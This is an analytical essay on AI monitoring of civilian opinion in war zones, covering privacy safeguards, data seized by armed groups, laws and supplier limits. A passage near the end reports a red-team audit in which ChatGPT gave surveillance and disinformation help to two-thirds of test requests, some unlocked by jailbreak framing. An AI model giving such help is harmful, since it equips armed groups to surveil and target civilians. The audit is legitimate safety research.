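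Palestinians in the West Bank have fewer options. Israel is not a party to the European Convention, and at the time of the Committee's 2022 review, it had not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee. The United States had not accepted it by 2023 either. Residents of Crimea could take earlier violations to the court in Strasbourg, but Russian law forbids the authorities to carry out its judgments issued after 15 March 2022. The photojournalist's widow and children, for example, may never receive the €10,000 that the court awarded them against Russia in 2025.

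Human Rights Watch has asked states to give people accessible ways to seek redress for harm from military AI. It also wants states to keep data gathered in violation of human rights out of any system that contributes to the use of force. Under such a rule, a military could not use unlawfully intercepted calls to help select a target, however accurate the model that analysed them.

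## Can technical design prevent misuse?

Technical design can make it very hard to identify angry individuals from a map of public anger. It can't stop an army from attacking a village that the map shows as hostile, and most safeguards fail if the army running the system wants to misuse it.

Much of the practical guidance comes from aid organisations, which hold sensitive records in places where armed groups may want them. In *Designing for Data Protection*, a chapter of an ICRC handbook, Troncoso and Lueks warn that following data protection rules may not remove every risk. They advise designers to identify exactly what a system needs to achieve and then build one that can do only that. For example, a system for deciding where to investigate night raids needs only a figure for each district, so the safest version holds no data that could answer a question about a particular resident.

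### What each safeguard blocks

| Safeguard | Misuse it makes harder | Cost to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Surveying people who agree to take part, instead of scraping posts | Building files on people who never agreed | Slower, and interviewers need safe access |
| Processing messages on the owner's phone | Reading everyone's messages in one place | Analysts can't see the software's mistakes |
| Deleting text and identifiers early | Reading old messages, listing their authors, joining them to other data | Analysts can't relabel old messages |
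| Minimum group sizes | Working out one person's answer from a figure about a few people | Small communities vanish from the map |
| Delayed release | Using the figures to plan today's operation | Warnings arrive late |
| Custody by a body outside the army | Running new queries, passing records on | Someone has to fund and protect that body |
| Logs of every query | Searching in secret | Someone independent has to read them |

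Consent protects people only if they can refuse. In 2018 UNHCR and the government of Bangladesh jointly registered Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, who needed the resulting identity card to get aid. By 2021 Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. The lists sent from 2019 onwards used data UNHCR had helped to collect. Of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch (2021) interviewed, 23 said they had believed the registration was only for counting people and giving them access to services. The other remembered being asked about Myanmar but didn't think he could refuse and still get the card.

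UNHCR replies that refugees were "separately and expressly asked" for consent. Twenty-four interviews can't show how many of the hundreds of thousands of registered refugees misunderstood. But a refugee's answer is poor evidence of consent when it is given at a desk that also controls access to food, however clearly staff explain the question. The people who recruit a survey panel should have no connection with aid, permits or checkpoints.

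Early deletion is the simplest form of data minimisation (keeping no more than necessary). Replacing names with numbers is a weaker measure. *Basic Principles of Data Protection*, from the same ICRC handbook, calls it good practice but not anonymisation, because someone with additional information can often restore the identities. Deletion makes it harder to check the software against old posts, but analysts could keep a small test set of posts from people who agreed and delete everything else.

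Withholding figures for small groups is simple, but the protection is easy to defeat. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suppress cancer statistics based on fewer than 15 cases. Suppose a monitoring system uses the same rule and hides the count of hostile people in one village. If the published district total is 60 and the other villages add up to 52, anyone can subtract to find that the hidden count is 8. The rule also fails if all 40 people in a group give the same answer, because the group is large enough to publish and publishing the result reveals what each person said.

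### Hiding one person's answer with noise

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. A program adds random noise to each figure, so that the figure reveals little about whether a particular person said yes or no. Take two sets of survey answers, A and B, that are identical except for one person's. A method is differentially private if, for every possible result:

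probability of the result from A ≤ e^ε × probability of the result from B

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, changing one person's answer can make any given result at most about 1.65 times as likely.

Suppose 24 of 40 people surveyed in a village are hostile to the army. One person can change that count by at most one, so the program adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, with a scale of 1/ε = 2. The noise's standard deviation, a measure of typical error, is √2 × 2, or about 2.8 people, so the published count might be 21 or 27.

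An error of 2.8 people is about 7 percentage points in a sample of 40, roughly as much as random sampling already causes. In a district sample of 4,000, it is 0.07 points, too small for a commander to notice.

An officer might know how 39 of the 40 villagers answered and think there is a 30% chance that the last one, a baker, is hostile. With the exact count, the officer could work out whether the baker is hostile, but the noisy count can't move the officer's estimate below about 21% or above about 41%.

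Repeated releases use up this protection because the noise averages out. If the same 40 people gave the same answers every week, the average of 52 noisy counts would typically be within 0.4 people of the truth, and the officer could guess the baker's answer correctly about nine times in ten. In the formula, the values of ε add up, so 52 releases at 0.5 come to 26. To keep the yearly total at 0.5, the program has to divide it among the releases, which makes each one noisier:

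| Releases a year | ε for each | Noise in a village sample of 40 | Noise in a district sample of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 7 points | 0.07 points |
| 12 | 0.042 | 85 points | 0.85 points |
| 52 | 0.0096 | 368 points | 3.7 points |

Monthly figures are still useful for the district but not for the village. Surveying different people each time avoids most of the problem, because each person then contributes to only one release. Asking the same people several questions makes the problem worse.

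Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock (2023), in *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response*, tested differential privacy on phone location records. These included records from 2.8 million subscribers during the 2015 battle of Kunduz in Afghanistan, which displaced more than 100,000 people. In this test and another on an earthquake in Rwanda, noisy figures at ε = 0.5 still identified the three main areas of displacement with at least 90% accuracy. An aid agency could have sent tents to nearly the same places without seeing exact counts.

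When the noise hid single trips, the province-level estimate of how many people left Kunduz was off by 2% to 3%. When it hid all of a person's trips, the error rose to between 15% and 18%. Designers of systems that monitor posts face the same choice between protecting each post and protecting everything a person writes. If the ε is 0.5 per post, a resident who writes fifty posts has a total ε of 25. A buyer therefore needs to ask the supplier whether the promised ε covers a post or a person, and over what period.

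Kohli and colleagues also tested whether a program could work out from the totals alone whose records had gone into them. With exact totals, it scored 0.62 to 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding noise to the totals lowered the score by at most 3%. The exact totals already revealed little, so the mathematical guarantee added only modest practical protection in this test.

### Why noise does not protect a village

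Differential privacy is meant to leave facts about groups visible. If 320 of 400 people surveyed in a village are hostile, noise of 2.8 people changes the 80% figure by less than a percentage point. An officer can still conclude that any resident, including one who never took the survey, is probably hostile. An army can also shell the village without knowing anyone's name.

A designer could add enough noise to hide 40 people's answers at once instead of one person's. Each person's share of ε would then be 0.5 / 40, and the standard deviation would be about 113 people. A district figure based on 4,000 answers would remain useful, with a typical error of 2.8 points, but a figure for a village with 40 answers would be useless because the typical error would exceed the number of answers. The army could therefore not receive a usable figure for the village's mood if the noise were set to hide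 that mood from it.

*Basic Principles of Data Protection*, a piece of humanitarian guidance, gives the example of an aid organisation that reveals how many people are fleeing an area and publishes aerial images, which an armed group then uses to find them and take reprisals. This can happen even if neither the number nor the images are personal data. Publishing a week later might have saved these people, because they would have moved on, but delay does much less to protect a village, which stays in the same place.

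The alternative is to publish figures only for larger areas, where the noise matters less. In a simulated epidemic in Afghanistan, Kohli and colleagues found that decisions based on noisy data matched those based on exact data 96% to 99% of the time for provinces, but only 72% to 91% for districts. However, the province result compares noisy province figures with exact ones, so it doesn't measure what officials would lose by having no district figures.

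Reporting only district-level figures can severely weaken early warning. Suppose a district has 20 villages of equal size, and 20% of people in each are afraid of the soldiers. After a series of night raids, the share in one village jumps to 80%. The district figure rises to only 23%. With a sample of 4,000 people, an analyst could tell that the change was probably real, but not whether fear had risen sharply in one village or slightly in all of them.

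Breaking down data on harm by category, as the declaration on explosive weapons asks states to do, causes a similar problem. If a survey reached only 12 disabled women over 65 in a district, a minimum group size of 15 would remove them from the results, although they may be the people least able to flee. An investigator with access to the full answers could still examine their situation, which is one reason to have separate rules for what an independent body may see and what the army receives.

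### If the operator is the danger

The calculations so far assume that somebody trustworthy holds the exact answers and adds the noise. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that this central model gives the most accurate results, but that people often use differential privacy because they distrust whoever collects the data. If the army holds the answers, it can see them without the noise, so the noise protects residents only from others.

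In the local model, described in OpenDP's *The Local Model*, each person's phone adds the noise before sending anything. At ε = 0.5, a phone could send the true answer about 62% of the time and the opposite answer the other 38%, so nobody can be sure from one reply what the phone's owner thinks. The analyst then corrects the total as they would for a classifier that makes mistakes, except that the designer has chosen the error rate.

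This greatly reduces accuracy. The noise in a district sample of 4,000 rises from 0.07 points to about 3 points, and in a village sample of 40 it reaches 31 points. The method also works only if residents can trust the app. An operator who can update the app can make it send the true answers. Soldiers who search phones at a checkpoint may also treat having the app as suspicious.

| Safeguard | If the operator is hostile | If someone seizes the equipment |
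|---|---|---|
| Consenting panel | Fails, because the operator has the answers | Exposes members' contact details if they are still stored |
| Processing or adding noise on the phone | Holds unless the operator controls the app | Protects central records, but not the phones |
| Early deletion | Fails if the operator keeps a secret copy | Holds for everything already deleted |
| Minimum groups, delay and central noise | Fail, because the operator has the exact data | Fail if the exact data are still stored |
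| Outside custody | Holds if the custodian can refuse the army | Holds if the equipment is out of reach |
| Query logs | Help only if an outsider keeps a copy | No protection |

The main protection against a hostile army is to have an outside custodian hold the data. Residents then have to trust the custodian, rather than the army's officers, to prevent harmful searches. The custodian can release a fixed set of district figures and reject all other queries, including pairs that would reveal someone's data when one result is subtracted from the other. A query log lets an auditor check this afterwards. But if the custodian allows searches by name, the log becomes a list of people the army is interested in, and it needs as much protection as the original data.

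The Rohingya case shows that custody by a UN agency isn't enough to prevent misuse if the agency has agreed to share the records. UNHCR could not control what Bangladesh sent to Myanmar once Bangladesh had the data. A custodian that gives out only district figures has no such records to share.

### What happened when armed groups seized the equipment

The Taliban's return to power in Afghanistan in August 2021 tested several ways of storing data. US forces had used handheld scanners to record Afghans' fingerprints, irises and faces. According to Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, two members of the US military said each device could hold at least several thousand profiles, including which US agency a person worked for. The Taliban reportedly captured some of the devices. A former military commander said the Taliban detained him for 12 days, scanned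 him with one of the devices and told him they would kill him if it confirmed he had been in the military, but it found no match.

A payroll system for soldiers and police may have fared better. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that they believed the United States had taken the servers out of the country. Another former official said the Taliban did have access, so it is unclear whether the data was protected. Relying on such a plan would be risky in any case, because someone has to move or disconnect the servers before the other side arrives.

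Passwords offer weak protection when the people who know them can't leave. One judge said the Taliban summoned his court administrator and ordered him to hand over the password to a criminal case system. Some Afghans had anticipated this and withheld information when they registered for identity cards. Five of the six judges interviewed did not give their profession, and an army deputy commander said he was a farmer. Withholding this information may have protected them better than any feature of the system, but a survey will also be less accurate if people hide what matters most.

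The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, have repeatedly raided aid offices. According to CIHRS, a regional human rights organisation, their forces stormed UN buildings in Sanaa on 31 August 2025, demanded staff members by name, took laptops and servers, and searched personal phones. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that by early January they were holding at least 69 UN staff. They had also raided a social research centre, the sort of place that might run an independent survey, and detained a sociologist and two colleagues.

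The raids have continued. Le Poidevin (2026) reports that in January the Houthis took telecommunications equipment from at least six unstaffed UN offices in Sanaa. In September they seized a UN compound in the port of Mokha after its staff had left, according to Xinhua's *UN voices concern over seizure of aid facility in Yemen's Mokha* (2026). None of these accounts establishes what data the equipment contained or whether the Houthis used that data. But they show that an office in territory an armed group controls is a bad place to keep the only safeguard against that group reading people's answers. Agencies also lost access to information they needed for their own work, so a secure copy abroad would have helped them as well as the people whose answers it contained.

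The Red Cross is developing a digital emblem, an electronic counterpart to the red cross on a hospital roof (ICRC, 2024). It could help military hackers who want to obey the law avoid protected servers, but it would do nothing to deter someone who is looking for those servers.

### A design for a protective system

A protective system could rely on an independent survey organisation with its servers outside the conflict area. Each month the organisation would question a new random sample of 400 adults in each district, without contacting anyone twice in the same year. Interviewers would ask about harm and fear, such as whether people avoid a road because of soldiers, but not whether they support the army or its enemy. Fear scores could still be abused, but they are a less obvious guide to whom to attack than hostility scores.

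The organisation would store each person's contact details separately from their answers and delete the contact details after the interview. It would publish three district figures a month, each with noise at ε = 0.5, for a total ε of 1.5 per person over the year. The noise would add about 0.7 points of typical error to a survey that already has a margin of error of about five points. The organisation would delete the individual answers after checking the figures. An auditor in another country would keep the query logs, and the army would have no access to the system.

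People who wanted to report a particular raid could contact a separate complaints body, which would investigate and pass on only what they agreed to share. The body could also send investigators to any district where fear had risen sharply.

The army could no longer look up a resident, list angry people, match answers to phone records or rank villages. It could still misuse the district figures, for example by aiming propaganda at the most frightened district. It could also intercept calls with a different system, which no safeguard in this one would prevent.

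The protective uses would also become less effective. Nobody could follow the same people over time, measure a small minority's fear or get a warning within hours. If night raids raised fear from 20% to 50% in half of a district's villages, the next monthly figure would rise by about 15 points, and the commander would have good reason to investigate. But if the raids terrified only one village out of 20, the 3-point rise would be indistinguishable from the survey's ordinary error, and the commander would learn of it only if someone there dared to complain.

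## Who can set and enforce limits?

In October 2024 the US government banned its national security agencies from using AI to infer an individual's emotions, with some exceptions. It rescinded the ban in June 2026. Statutes, treaties, suppliers' terms and buyers' contracts set other limits, but many exempt armies or protect only a country's own people.

How much a rule protects someone in an occupied town depends on whether it covers foreign civilians in war, and whether it covers aggregate measures, such as a hostility score for a village, as well as data on individuals. It also depends on who checks compliance and what happens after a breach.

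| Rule | Foreign civilians in war? | Aggregates? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, 2024 (rescinded) | Partly | Mostly not | Officials of the same government | Internal measures |
| US memorandum, 2026 | Only where other law protects them | Not mentioned | Commanders and agency heads | Internal measures, or lost contracts for companies |
| German review of foreign intelligence | Yes | Yes, if they come from bulk interception | Independent judges | The interception must stop |
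| EU AI Act | Not from purely military systems | Same exclusion | Regulators, for civilian uses | Fines, for civilian uses |
| Council of Europe convention | Not in matters of defence | Same exclusion | Other member states | Diplomatic pressure |
| EU export controls | Yes | Rarely | National authorities | Refused licences and penalties |
| Microsoft's terms | Yes | Yes, if they rest on mass surveillance | Microsoft | Loss of service |
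| Surveillance limits in AI companies' Pentagon contracts | No | No | The company and the Pentagon | A contract dispute |
| An aid agency's contract | If the agency asks for it | If the agency asks for it | An auditor, if the contract allows one | Termination |

### Rules that governments set for themselves

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) barred US agencies from certain uses of AI, including profiling or tracking people solely because they exercised rights under the US Constitution and domestic law. Civilians in other countries generally have no such rights, so this ban did little to protect people such as Afghan villagers.

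Another ban was more useful to foreigners because it had no nationality limit. It barred agencies from using AI to "detect, measure, or infer an individual's emotional state" from data about that person without "a lawful and justified reason". In the night raids example, a list of angry residents would have been hard to reconcile with this ban, although a commander might have argued that protecting soldiers was a justified reason. The army could also have changed the label to "opposes the patrols", which describes a stance rather than an emotion.

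The ban probably didn't cover district maps, because it applied only to systems whose "intent or purpose" was to infer an individual's emotion. A commander who wanted a percentage for a district could say that labelling each message was just a step in calculating it.

The framework also required safeguards for AI that classified someone as a security threat, if the result could affect that person's safety or liberty. Agencies had to test such a system in realistic conditions and check whether its accuracy differed greatly between demographic groups. A proper test would have shown that the program in the earlier example wrongly flagged southerners three times as often as northerners.

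Enforcement was weak. According to the text in *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, an agency's chief AI officer could waive the testing requirements for a year at a time if they would unacceptably impede critical operations, but could not waive the bans. Agencies reported their high-impact uses to the White House, while the public was to learn only the number of waivers. The framework gave nobody a right to sue, so a person whom soldiers detained because of a banned emotion score could not have enforced the ban in court.

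The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, rescinds the 2024 memorandum that the framework implemented, together with "associated guidance". It doesn't mention the framework by name.

The new memorandum does not ban inferring emotions. It forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which mostly repeats limits set by other rules, and its privacy clause refers to "American citizens". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. Like the framework, the memorandum creates no enforceable rights. It ordered a new governance policy within 90 days and a classified annex, so some detailed limits may be secret.

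*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the US privacy group EPIC, accuses the government of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution after a period in which AI companies faced relatively few restrictions. Both have a point, because the memorandum requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, which could reduce false flags, but barely addresses whom agencies may monitor.

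The memo also leaves open who decides what is lawful. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* lists the AI company, the executive branch, the courts and Congress as candidates. The choice matters greatly for monitoring abroad because the US government interprets its human rights duties there narrowly. If the government's own interpretation prevails, "lawful" surveillance of an occupied town could include nearly everything short of coercion. Congress could restore the 2024 ban as a statute, which a president couldn't cancel with a memorandum.

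Other military AI policies are mostly statements of principle. Since 2022, Britain's defence ministry has required its staff to consider how an AI system affects people throughout the system's life. NATO's principles include lawfulness, traceability and the reduction of bias. Both sets of principles apply wherever the forces operate, so they cover foreign civilians, but neither has a list of banned uses like the American one. Human Rights Watch argues that international declarations on military AI, including one the United States launched in 2023, use abstract language of "responsibility" that can obscure what states already owe under international law.

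Germany has a much stronger check on one kind of monitoring. After the Constitutional Court's 2020 ruling on spying abroad, parliament created an Independent Control Council. Since 2022, judges on the council have reviewed the foreign intelligence service's bulk interception before it starts, and the service has to stop if they find it unlawful. This protects people whether the service wants to identify individuals or estimate overall sentiment. But the review doesn't cover everything the German armed forces collect themselves, and the judges apply the law as parliament wrote it, which gives the service broad powers.

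### What statutes and treaties leave out

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a soldier or a private contractor operates them. If a company sells the same sentiment tool to an army and a police force, the tool must meet the Act's requirements because the police use it, but the army's use remains exempt. Function creep can therefore bring a military tool under the Act when the police adopt it, or take a police tool outside the Act when an army adopts it for purely military work.

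Even without this exclusion, the Act would do little for civilians in a foreign war. Its ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover text, and its duties for suppliers apply mainly when a system is sold or used in the EU, or when its results are used there. A European company that sells only to an army elsewhere is unlikely to face the Act's fines, which can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices.

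The legal reason for the exclusion is that EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act's preamble adds that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. This argument, like Israel's about human rights law, is more convincing for attacks than for monitoring.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a similar gap. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. Its signatories include the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU. For the activities it covers, governments report to one another on their compliance, and no court hears complaints.

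EU data protection law can protect people outside the EU, because it covers people of any nationality when a company established in the EU processes their data. When the Israeli army's Unit 8200 stored Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, Microsoft's European operations arguably had duties under that law, even though the army did not. An army can prevent the law from applying by storing its data elsewhere.

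#### Export controls

Export controls, unusually, are meant partly to protect people abroad. Under a 2021 EU regulation, a government can require a licence for surveillance technology that isn't on any control list if it may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such a purpose through its own checks must tell the authorities, who can refuse the licence. Companies that export without a required licence face penalties under national law.

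Export control definitions fit sentiment monitoring badly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls, lists certain systems that search communications by a name, phone number or similar identifier and then map people's relationships or track their movements. A program that labels a million posts and reports a percentage for each district would probably not meet this definition, because it isn't designed to pursue individuals. The EU's rule is broader but covers only products "specially designed" for covert surveillance, which a general language model is not.

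Export licensing also works only for things a seller can withhold. The control lists generally exempt software that anyone can obtain freely, so an army can download a capable language model and run it on its own computers. Controls are more useful for interception equipment, phone-hacking software and systems that a supplier has to install and maintain. Without intercepted calls, the army would have to rely on public posts.

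#### UN talks in 2026

Governments, companies and campaigners held informal talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, at the UN General Assembly's request. Such talks can't create binding law, but they can shape what governments later negotiate. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons concern machines that select and attack targets themselves, which a sentiment map doesn't do.

For the June exchanges, Human Rights Watch proposed an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards. It also asked militaries to disclose what role AI plays in their use of force. These proposals would cover foreign civilians and would presumably stop an army from choosing villages to bomb by an AI hostility score. They would not stop soldiers from arresting people for angry messages unless governments treated arrest as a use of force. Human Rights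 Watch chose to focus on attacks because they affect civilians most directly. But arrest has been the best-documented harm from monitoring opinion, in places such as Crimea and the West Bank.

### Can suppliers refuse?

A supplier can refuse a customer faster than governments can negotiate limits, and it can apply the same terms in every country. But it has a financial reason to sell, and a determined customer may have other ways to get the product.

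The second problem is that a refusal has little effect if a reseller can serve the same customer on different terms. OpenAI reportedly refused to let Unit 8200 run its model on an internal system, where the company could not have observed its use. The Israeli army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which sells them on its cloud service. According to the Associated Press, the army's use of AI from the two companies in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the attack of October 2023. OpenAI had meanwhile removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy. There is no public evidence that Unit 8200 used these purchases for the work OpenAI had turned down.

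#### Microsoft's restriction of services

Microsoft went further in September 2025, when it disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the reports about Unit 8200's stored calls. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians in any country. That rule protects foreign civilians in war, and because it concerns how an army gathers data, it should apply even if the army wants only a percentage for each district.

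The weakness was in checking how the technology was used. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It changed course only after journalists published details that summer. To protect customers' privacy, its second review examined Microsoft's own business records, not the contents of the unit's files. This policy is sensible for most customers, but it means a supplier may not know what an army is doing with rented storage.

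The penalty was also limited. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data out of the Netherlands by the time Microsoft acted. Losing the service probably caused delay and expense, but it did not destroy the recorded calls.

#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, a supplier's limits led to a legal fight with the government. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, had banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans" in its Pentagon contracts. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. In February he demanded that Anthropic accept such a term, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department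 told its staff to remove it within 180 days.

Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could legally designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different law. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

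On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former US officials supported the request and warned of a threat to "all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

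As of September, with the outcome still undecided, the military expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The refusal hurt Anthropic more than it constrained the Pentagon, because the Pentagon had several suppliers and could replace one that refused.

The June memorandum could make supplier limits harder to enforce. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. Microsoft could cut off the Israeli unit because it had this kind of control. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to temporary exceptions.

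#### The word "domestic"

Even if Anthropic wins, its surveillance limit will not protect civilians in a foreign war. The company's chief executive opposed mass domestic surveillance but supported "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon likewise prohibits only "domestic" mass surveillance. Under either limit, the US military could use a language model to read every message in an occupied town.

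Human Rights Watch notes reports that US forces used Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to identify priority targets in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Neither of Anthropic's two contractual limits ruled out that work as long as people made the decisions.

Foreign civilians already have less protection from monitoring than a government's own citizens, because they can't vote out the government whose army monitors them. One argument for treating the two populations differently is that a government can use domestic monitoring to keep itself in power, while every state spies abroad to learn about threats. But the need to learn about threats is a better reason to look for particular threats than to record the opinions of a whole town. A supplier could allow the search for particular threats and still forbid the recording of a town's opinions by banning mass surveillance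 of civilians anywhere, as Microsoft says it does.

#### How often does a chatbot refuse?

A supplier can also train its model to refuse harmful requests. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested how well this works in the free web version of OpenAI's ChatGPT between March and May 2026. The audit used 110 requests in seven categories, including tracking individuals, writing surveillance code and planning disinformation. Half asked plainly for help, and the other half used "jailbreaks", wording meant to get past a model's safeguards, such as presenting the request as fiction. Each request went to ChatGPT in a new session without an account, and one person read and labelled every response.

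| Type of request | Number | Answered with substantive guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55 | 33 (60.0%) |
| Jailbreak | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| All | 110 | 73 (66.4%) |

When ChatGPT did not help with a plain request, Hussain repeated it with a standard jailbreak phrase in front. This produced guidance for 8 of the remaining 22 requests. Some of those eight might have succeeded on a second attempt without the phrase, because chatbots can answer the same question differently. The 60% and 72.7% figures do not measure the effect of jailbreaks either, because the two sets of requests asked for different things.

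ChatGPT wrote a program that silently records a Telegram group, maps the relationships in it and ranks the ten most influential accounts. When asked to profile people's politics in bulk, it described suitable methods, including sentiment analysis, before declining to write a script. Requests that combined several kinds of surveillance succeeded most often (11 of 12), and disinformation requests least often (8 of 18).

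ChatGPT helped with two-thirds of the surveillance requests in the audit, but that rate may not hold for surveillance requests in general. Hussain developed the requests by trial and error to see what the system could produce, and some of them, such as designing a camera network, have ordinary uses. OpenAI's website also did not show which version of the model was answering. Two other language models agreed with the human labels between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the result.

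The results matter most for armed groups with few programmers. A large intelligence service can write such tools itself, while a militia might gain a lot from a chatbot that combines scattered technical information and corrects its code. Suppliers can still ban users after a model has helped them. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a protest-monitoring tool that the operators said would inform the Chinese authorities. But a company has to see how its model is being used before it can ban anyone, and it can't see what a group does with a downloaded model on its own computer.

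### What buyers and funders can demand

Monitoring tools are easy to buy. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the reporter Sam Biddle observes that capabilities people once associated with spy agencies are ones "you can now just buy". That gives buyers some influence over how companies design the tools, particularly aid agencies and the donors who fund them. An agency that pays for monitoring in a war zone could require these terms:

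- **Purpose:** the supplier may use the data only to estimate fear and harm in each district, and may not train other products on it.
- **Output:** the software has no search by name, account or phone number, and the supplier may not add one.
- **Testing:** the supplier measures error rates in each dialect before the first use and after every change of model.
- **Sharing:** no data goes to an army, a police force or another customer.
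- **Disclosure:** the supplier names its military, intelligence and police customers, and reports new ones within 30 days.
- **Breach:** the agency can end the contract at once, recover its money and have an auditor confirm that the supplier has deleted the data.

These contract terms would cover foreign civilians and aggregate data, which most of the laws do not. But they would bind only the supplier and the agency, and residents would usually have no right to enforce them. A court can also order a company to hand over data whatever its contract says. Buying a system that never stores individual records is therefore safer than relying on a promise not to share them.

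An audit must also be able to find rare abuses. Suppose staff make 50,000 queries a month and 1% of them break the rules. An auditor who reads a random 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten queries break the rules, the chance falls to about 6%, even though each of those queries could lead to an arrest. The auditor would need software that checks every query. The auditor should also report to the donor instead of the supplier.

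If a supplier disclosed its military clients, an agency could better foresee how armed groups might treat the agency's staff. For example, development organisations whose surveys used Premise's app might have wanted to know that the company had pitched the same app to US special forces. But some contracts are secret, and publishing a client list could endanger the supplier's local workers. The supplier could instead tell the agency in confidence.

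A rule excluding companies that do intelligence or targeting work for a party to the conflict being monitored would address the connection most likely to get people hurt. It would also rule out far fewer suppliers than refusing every company with military customers, which would be impractical because most large cloud providers have some.

Investors can apply pressure too, but it is usually weak because other investors can buy the shares they sell. In 2024 the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold its shares in Palantir, worth about $24 million, over concerns about the company's work for Israel. A donor has more influence over an aid project because the project may not go ahead without the donor's money. However, donor governments may have their own interest in the data, especially if their forces are fighting in the same country.

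An aid agency would use procurement to add limits, but an army can use it to remove them, as Hegseth's "any lawful use" order did. Legislators who want an army to buy safer systems would therefore have to set the terms themselves and give someone outside the army the right to inspect what it buys.

### Do published limits help the enemy?

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some details of their monitoring secret. If an army announced that it read only certain Telegram channels, enemy fighters would use others. If it promised to withdraw patrols from any district where more than 40% of residents reported fear, an armed group could threaten people into saying they were afraid.

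Supporters of fewer limits also worry about enemies that have none. According to the June memorandum, competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". On this view, an army that has to test its software for each dialect may be slower than an enemy that doesn't.

Publishing a ban on particular uses reveals much less than publishing a description of methods. If an enemy learns that an army will not detain people for being angry, it still doesn't know which calls the army intercepts or how the army finds people planning attacks. Some fighters might abuse the rule by posing as merely angry. But humanitarian law already includes public limits that fighters can exploit, such as the protection of hospitals, and armies accept this risk because the limits protect civilians.

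The rescinded US framework required departments to publish any categories of prohibited and high-impact AI that they added, but let them put sensitive details in classified annexes. In Germany, judges can examine secret operations without publishing what they find. An army could adopt both compromises by publicly banning certain uses and having its methods reviewed in secret.

How much intelligence an army loses also depends on what a limit forbids. In the earlier example, 96% of the people listed as planning violence were listed wrongly, so the army would lose little useful intelligence if it were barred from detaining people because of such a list. It would lose a great deal if it could not intercept the calls of known fighters, but none of the rules discussed here would forbid that.

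Commanders reasonably do not want a supplier to be able to switch off a system during a battle, even for a good reason. A contract could require the supplier to keep essential services running for a fixed period after a dispute begins, while an independent body decides whether the army broke the terms. Soldiers would keep the tools they need for their safety during that period, but a unit misusing those tools would keep them too.
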